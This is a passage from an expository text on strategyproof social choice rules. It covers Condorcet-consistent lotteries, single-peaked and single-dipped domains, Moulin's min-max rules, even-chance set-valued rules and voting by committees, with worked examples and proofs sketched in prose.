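The general conjecture is hard to prove because some rules come very close to satisfying all three conditions. One such rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise, it counts how many other alternatives each alternative beats, and gives each a chance of winning proportional to its count raised to a fixed power *k*. A dominated alternative has a lower count than the one that dominates it, so its chance approaches zero as *k* grows. On the first profile, the counts for *a* to *e* are 1, 3, 1, 2 and 3. The dominated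 alternative *d* wins with probability 0.2 if *k* is 1, but with probability below 0.01 if *k* is 10.

Such a rule is weakly strategyproof because a lie can only lower the score of the voter's favourite alternative and raise the score of his least favourite. If the lie raises the total of all scores, his favourite's chance falls. If it lowers the total, his least favourite's chance rises. If the total stays the same, the chance falls for the alternative he ranks highest among those whose scores change. In each case, some utility function consistent with his ranking makes the lie unprofitable. Scores of zero and Condorcet winners need separate treatment.

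A committee could therefore make the chance of electing a dominated candidate as small as it likes, if it accepts a lottery with very unequal odds. This depends on the weak condition. In *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022) assume instead that a voter prefers the lottery more likely to give him the better outcome when both are drawn independently. This comparison ranks every pair of lotteries, so more lies count as manipulations. With at least four alternatives, no Condorcet-consistent lottery rule is then strategyproof, efficient or not.

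## Restricting the rankings voters may hold

The impossibility theorems assume that voters may submit any ranking, and their proofs rely on this. The two-voter proof of Gibbard's random dictatorship theorem, for example, depends on a profile in which each voter ranks the other's favourite second. But suppose the alternatives are five levels of spending on a library, from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). A voter who wants to spend as little as possible is unlikely to rank level 5 second. If no voter holds such a ranking, the profile that the proof depends on never occurs, and a compromise between 1 and 5 can win.

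Majority cycles also require unusual rankings. When three voters rank the alternatives *a*, *b*, *c*; *b*, *c*, *a*; and *c*, *a*, *b*, majorities form a cycle, and each alternative is some voter's last choice. If the alternatives are three spending levels and every voter dislikes moving away from his preferred level, nobody ranks the middle level last, so these three rankings can't all occur.

### Single-peaked rankings

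A ranking of alternatives on a line is single-peaked if the voter has one favourite, called the peak, and likes alternatives less the further they lie from it on the same side. The definition does not restrict comparisons between alternatives on opposite sides of the peak. If five alternatives are numbered 1 to 5 along the line, for example, a voter with peak 3 may prefer 1 to 4. Of the 120 strict rankings of these five alternatives, 16 are single-peaked.

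The median rule orders the voters' peaks and returns the middle one. It is strategyproof because a voter whose peak is below the median can only push the median up, away from his peak, and a voter whose peak is above it can only push it down. With an odd number of voters, the median peak is the Condorcet winner. The rule is therefore efficient, Condorcet-consistent and strategyproof, a combination that is impossible for five voters and five alternatives when all strict rankings are allowed.

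Hervé Moulin described a larger family of strategyproof single-winner rules in 1980, the min-max rules. Such a rule assigns a point *α*(*S*) on the line to every group *S* of voters. This point is the winner when everyone in *S* has the left end as his peak and everyone else has the right end. At any other profile, the winner is

the minimum, over all groups *S*, of the larger of *α*(*S*) and the highest peak in *S*.

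A min-max rule must assign the right end to the empty group and the left end to the whole electorate, and adding voters to a group must never move its point to the right. The median rule for five voters assigns the left end to groups of three or more and the right end to smaller ones. A rule that assigns the left end to every non-empty group returns the leftmost peak. The min-max rules are the only unanimous and strategyproof single-winner rules for single-peaked rankings.

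### Combining two single-winner rules

Rodríguez Álvarez gives a reason to allow ties even on a line. If 50 of 100 voters want *a* and the other 50 want *b*, a median rule has to pick one of them, although a shortlist of both seems more appropriate. He proves the following result for even-chance rules:

*If all rankings are single-peaked, an even-chance rule is unanimous and strongly strategyproof if and only if it always returns the winners of two fixed min-max rules.*

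Ingalagavi and Sadhukhan (2023), in *On a class of strategy-proof social choice correspondences with single-peaked utility functions*, had found the same class for ballots that rank sets. They assumed that the rule uses only each voter's favourite set, which Rodríguez Álvarez does not need to assume because his ballots rank only alternatives.

If five voters have peaks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the rule that combines the lowest peak with the median returns {1, 3}. Both levels are efficient because each is some voter's favourite. More generally, a level between the lowest and highest peaks is never dominated, since the voter with the highest peak prefers it to anything lower and the voter with the lowest peak prefers it to anything higher. Min-max winners lie in this range, so every rule in the theorem is ex post efficient.

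The voter with peak 3 may want to get rid of level 1. The table shows what he can achieve.

| Peak he reports | Chosen set |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | {1, 2} |
| 3 (honest) | {1, 3} |
| 4 or 5 | {1, 4} |

Level 1 stays in the set whatever he reports, and each lie replaces his favourite with something worse. The same reasoning works for every rule in the theorem, because drawing lots from the set is equivalent to tossing a fair coin between two single-winner rules, and a voter cannot get a better winner from either by lying.

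When voters may hold any strict ranking, Feldman's theorem allows only rules that return the favourites of one or two fixed voters. Here the set still has at most two members, but all five voters can influence it and the rule treats them equally. No voter is a nominator, because the set excludes any voter's peak that is above the median. Neither an optimist nor a pessimist can manipulate the rule, since no lie brings either member of the set closer to the voter's peak. The conclusion of the Duggan-Schwartz theorem therefore also fails on this restricted domain.

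The set cannot have three members. Suppose the voters in a group *S* rank the levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, all others rank them 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, and the rule returns {1, 3, 5}. Let the members of *S* switch one at a time to 3, 2, 1, 4, 5. Their top three levels are still 1, 2 and 3, so under strong strategyproofness the total probability of these levels stays at 2/3, and level 5 keeps its 1/3. But everyone now prefers 3 to both 1 and 2, so level 3 must win with probability 2/3, which is impossible under an even-chance rule. Rodríguez Álvarez generalizes this argument and combines it with a theorem by Lars Ehlers, Hans Peters and Ton Storcken, which implies that a rule's results at such polarized profiles determine its results at every profile.

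These results depend on voters' true rankings being single-peaked. Suppose the voter with peak 5 thinks a half-funded library is worse than almost none, and ranks the levels 5, 1, 2, 3, 4. If he reports 1 as his peak, the set changes from {1, 3} to {1, 2}, which he prefers. If voters could report only their peaks, his unusual ranking would be hidden, but he would still have a reason to lie.

### Unequal odds on a line

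If voters expect unequal odds, the rule that combines the lowest peak with the median can be manipulated. Suppose the prior probabilities of levels 1 to 5 are 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.15. The voter with peak 3 has utility 1 for level 3, 0.9 for level 2 and 0 for level 1. If he reports his true peak, the outcome is {1, 3}, which gives him an expected utility of 1/3. If he reports 2, the outcome is {1, 2}, which gives him 0.6, because level 2 is much more likely than level 3 to be chosen over level 1.

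Arbitrary priors leave only dictatorships when rankings are unrestricted, but some fair rules survive on a line. Rodríguez Álvarez finds, as do Ingalagavi and Sadhukhan, that the two min-max rules must be adjacent: their points for each group of voters must be the same or next to each other. The chosen set is therefore always a single level or two neighbouring ones.

For example, the council could return {3, 4} whenever at least one peak is 3 or lower and at least one is 4 or higher. Otherwise, it returns the peak closest to this pair. For the five voters, the rule returns {3, 4}. A voter with a peak of 3 or lower can change this result only if every other peak is 4 or higher and he claims that his is too. The rule then returns a single level of 4 or higher, which he likes less than {3, 4} under any prior.

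If all voters share a prior that the designer knows, the two winners can be further apart, but only within a stretch of the line where all levels have the same prior probability.

### More than one dimension

A council that divides its budget between a library and a park has to choose a point in a plane. The closest equivalent of single-peakedness here is convexity. A voter has one favourite point, and if he likes *x* at least as much as *y*, he prefers every point between them to *y*. Rodríguez Álvarez proves that even under this restriction, in two or more dimensions, the only unanimous and strongly strategyproof even-chance rules return the favourite of one fixed voter or the favourites of two. The proof again turns the rule into a lottery. A theorem of Bhaskar Dutta, Hans Peters and Arunava Sen implies that this lottery is a random dictatorship, and the proof then uses Feldman's argument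 about equal chances.

Voters might also judge the two amounts separately, with a peak for each. Rodríguez Álvarez leaves this case open because he knows of no theorem on strategyproof lotteries that covers it.

### Single-dipped rankings

Voters often have one site where they least want a landfill or a prison. When the possible sites lie on a line, a ranking is single-dipped if the voter has one worst site, the dip, and, on each side of it, prefers sites that are further away. His favourite is then always one of the two ends of the line. If voters may have any single-dipped ranking, a unanimous and strategyproof rule that returns a single site can choose only one of the ends.

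*Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains* studies what changes when a rule can return several sites. It treats the set as the final outcome and compares sets by responsive dominance. A complete ranking of sets is responsive if replacing a member with a better site or adding a site better than all the members improves a set, and adding a site worse than all the members makes it worse. A voter prefers *X* to *Y* by responsive dominance if every responsive ranking consistent with his ranking of sites puts *X* above *Y*.

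Responsiveness leaves the order of some pairs of sets undetermined. If a voter ranks four sites 1, 2, 3, 4 from best to worst, a responsive ranking can put {1, 4} above {2, 3} by comparing the best members first, or {2, 3} above {1, 4} by comparing the worst members first.

The paper also requires top-selection, which means that every returned site must be some voter's favourite. With strict rankings, this is stronger than ex post efficiency. If there are only two voters, and one ranks the sites 1, 2, 3, 4 while the other ranks them 4, 3, 2, 1, all four sites are efficient, but top-selection allows only 1 and 4 to be returned.

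Call the two ends west and east. Top-selection leaves three possible results: west alone, east alone or both. A voter whose favourite is west ranks them

{west}, {west, east}, {east}.

Responsive dominance orders these three sets completely. Kelly's comparison gives the same order, so the result does not depend on knowing how a later tie-break would work.

*If all rankings are single-dipped, a rule satisfies top-selection and strategyproofness if and only if two linked families of winning groups determine its result.*

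One family contains the winning groups for west, and the other contains those for east. The rule returns an end exactly when the voters who like it best form a winning group for that end. Adding voters to a winning group leaves it winning, and the empty group never wins. However the electorate splits, at least one side must be a winning group for the end it likes best, because otherwise the rule would return nothing.

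If the rule treats voters equally, only the number of supporters matters. The table shows three rules for five voters.

| Voters who like east best | Three supporters needed | Two supporters needed | One supporter needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | west | west | west |
| 1 | west | west | both |
| 2 | west | both | both |
| 3 | east | both | both |
| 4 | east | east | both |
| 5 | east | east | east |

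The first rule is majority voting and never returns a tie. The second returns both ends if the vote is three to two, and the third is the omninomination rule. The ends may also need different numbers of supporters, as long as the two numbers add up to at most six. If west needed three and east needed four, for example, neither would win when three of the five voters liked east best.

Groups cannot manipulate these rules either. If a group's lie moves the result towards east, every member who gains from it likes east best. But these voters already support east, so lying can only reduce its support. The change would therefore require someone who likes west best to lie too, and that person would be worse off.

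Sometimes the outcome has to be a contiguous stretch of fixed length, such as adjoining plots of land for a hospital. For single-peaked rankings, *Strategy-proof interval-social choice correspondences over extended single-peaked domains* (Bhattacharya and Khare, 2024) obtains rules that generalize the median to such stretches. For single-dipped rankings, if all voters compare stretches by their best sites first, a unanimous and strategyproof rule can return only one of the two outermost stretches. The proof of this limit fails under responsive dominance, because a voter may be unable to compare those two stretches. *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains* gives a profile at which a rule could return a middle stretch, but it does not construct a complete strategyproof rule that does so.

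### Voting by committees

The two families of winning groups are a special case of a method for choosing any number of objects, such as new members of a club or bills in a legislature. In *Voting by Committees*, Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991) study voters with separable preferences over sets of objects. A preference is separable if each object either improves every set it is added to or makes every such set worse. A club member who wants an applicant only if the applicant's friend also joins does not have separable preferences.

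In voting by committees, each object has its own family of winning groups, and the rule chooses an object if its supporters form one of its winning groups. A club might require a majority for ordinary applicants and unanimity for one who would become treasurer. Because the rule may choose nothing, the winning groups for one object need not depend on those for another.

*If voters may have any separable preferences, a rule that can return every set of objects is strategyproof if and only if it is voting by committees.*

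Nobody can gain by lying because each vote affects only one object, and a voter's opinion of that object does not depend on what else the club chooses. No dictator is needed, but if voters could rank the sets in any way, each set would count as one alternative and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem would apply. Shimomura, in *Partially efficient voting by committees*, recalls a result of Barberà and colleagues that if voters may have any set as their favourite, and the rule meets some regularity conditions that exclude dictators, then voting by committees is strategyproof only if all preferences are separable.

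### What efficiency does to voting by committees

When the set is the final outcome, it is efficient if no other set is better for everyone. With three or more objects and separable preferences, only dictatorships are both strategyproof and efficient.

Suppose a club has three members and three applicants, *x*, *y* and *z*. Each member supports a different applicant, valuing that one at 3 and the other two at −1 each. Under majority voting, each applicant gets only one vote, so the club admits nobody, which is worth 0 to every member. Admitting all three would be worth 1 to each member.

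Lowering the threshold to one vote creates the opposite problem. If each member values his own applicant at 1 and the others at −1, the club admits all three applicants, which is worth −1 to every member, so all of them would rather admit nobody.

To see why only dictatorships remain, first divide the voters into two groups and consider two applicants.

| Assumption | Group 1's ranking | Group 2's ranking | Result | Better for all |
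|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 wins for *x* but not for *y* | {*x*, *y*}, {*y*}, {*x*}, ∅ | ∅, {*y*}, {*x*}, {*x*, *y*} | {*x*} | {*y*} |
| Group 1 wins for *x* and group 2 for *y* | {*x*}, ∅, {*x*, *y*}, {*y*} | {*y*}, ∅, {*x*, *y*}, {*x*} | {*x*, *y*} | ∅ |
| Group 1 loses for *x* and group 2 for *y* | {*x*}, {*x*, *y*}, ∅, {*y*} | {*y*}, {*x*, *y*}, ∅, {*x*} | ∅ | {*x*, *y*} |

Here ∅ means that the club admits nobody. An efficient rule must avoid all three cases, so the same groups must win for every applicant, and whenever the voters are split into two groups, exactly one must win.

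Suppose three groups of voters each support a different applicant, with the values 3 and −1 as before. One of the groups must win, because otherwise the club admits nobody, although everyone prefers to admit all three. If a smallest winning group had two or more members, it could be split into two parts, neither of which would win. The remaining voters would not win either, because their opponents do. None of these three groups would then win, which contradicts efficiency, so the smallest winning group has one member, who is a dictator.

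Shimomura proposes partial efficiency as a compromise between unanimity and full efficiency. It requires an efficient result only if some set is the first or second choice of every voter. In each row of the table, the better set is everyone's second choice, so partial efficiency is enough for the first part of the argument. Partial efficiency does not force a dictatorship, because in the example with three applicants, the set that everyone prefers is only their fourth choice.

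With an odd number of voters, majority voting on each applicant is the only strategyproof and partially efficient rule that treats voters equally. No such rule exists for an even number, because the voters could split into two equal groups, and exactly one of them would have to win. Extending the efficiency condition to sets among everyone's top three choices does not change these results, but extending it to the top four leaves only dictatorships if there are at least three applicants. With two applicants, majority voting among an odd number of voters is fully efficient.

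With four voters, there are 166 possible families of winning groups for each applicant, so there are more than 4.5 million ways of voting by committees with three applicants. The only efficient ones are the four dictatorships.
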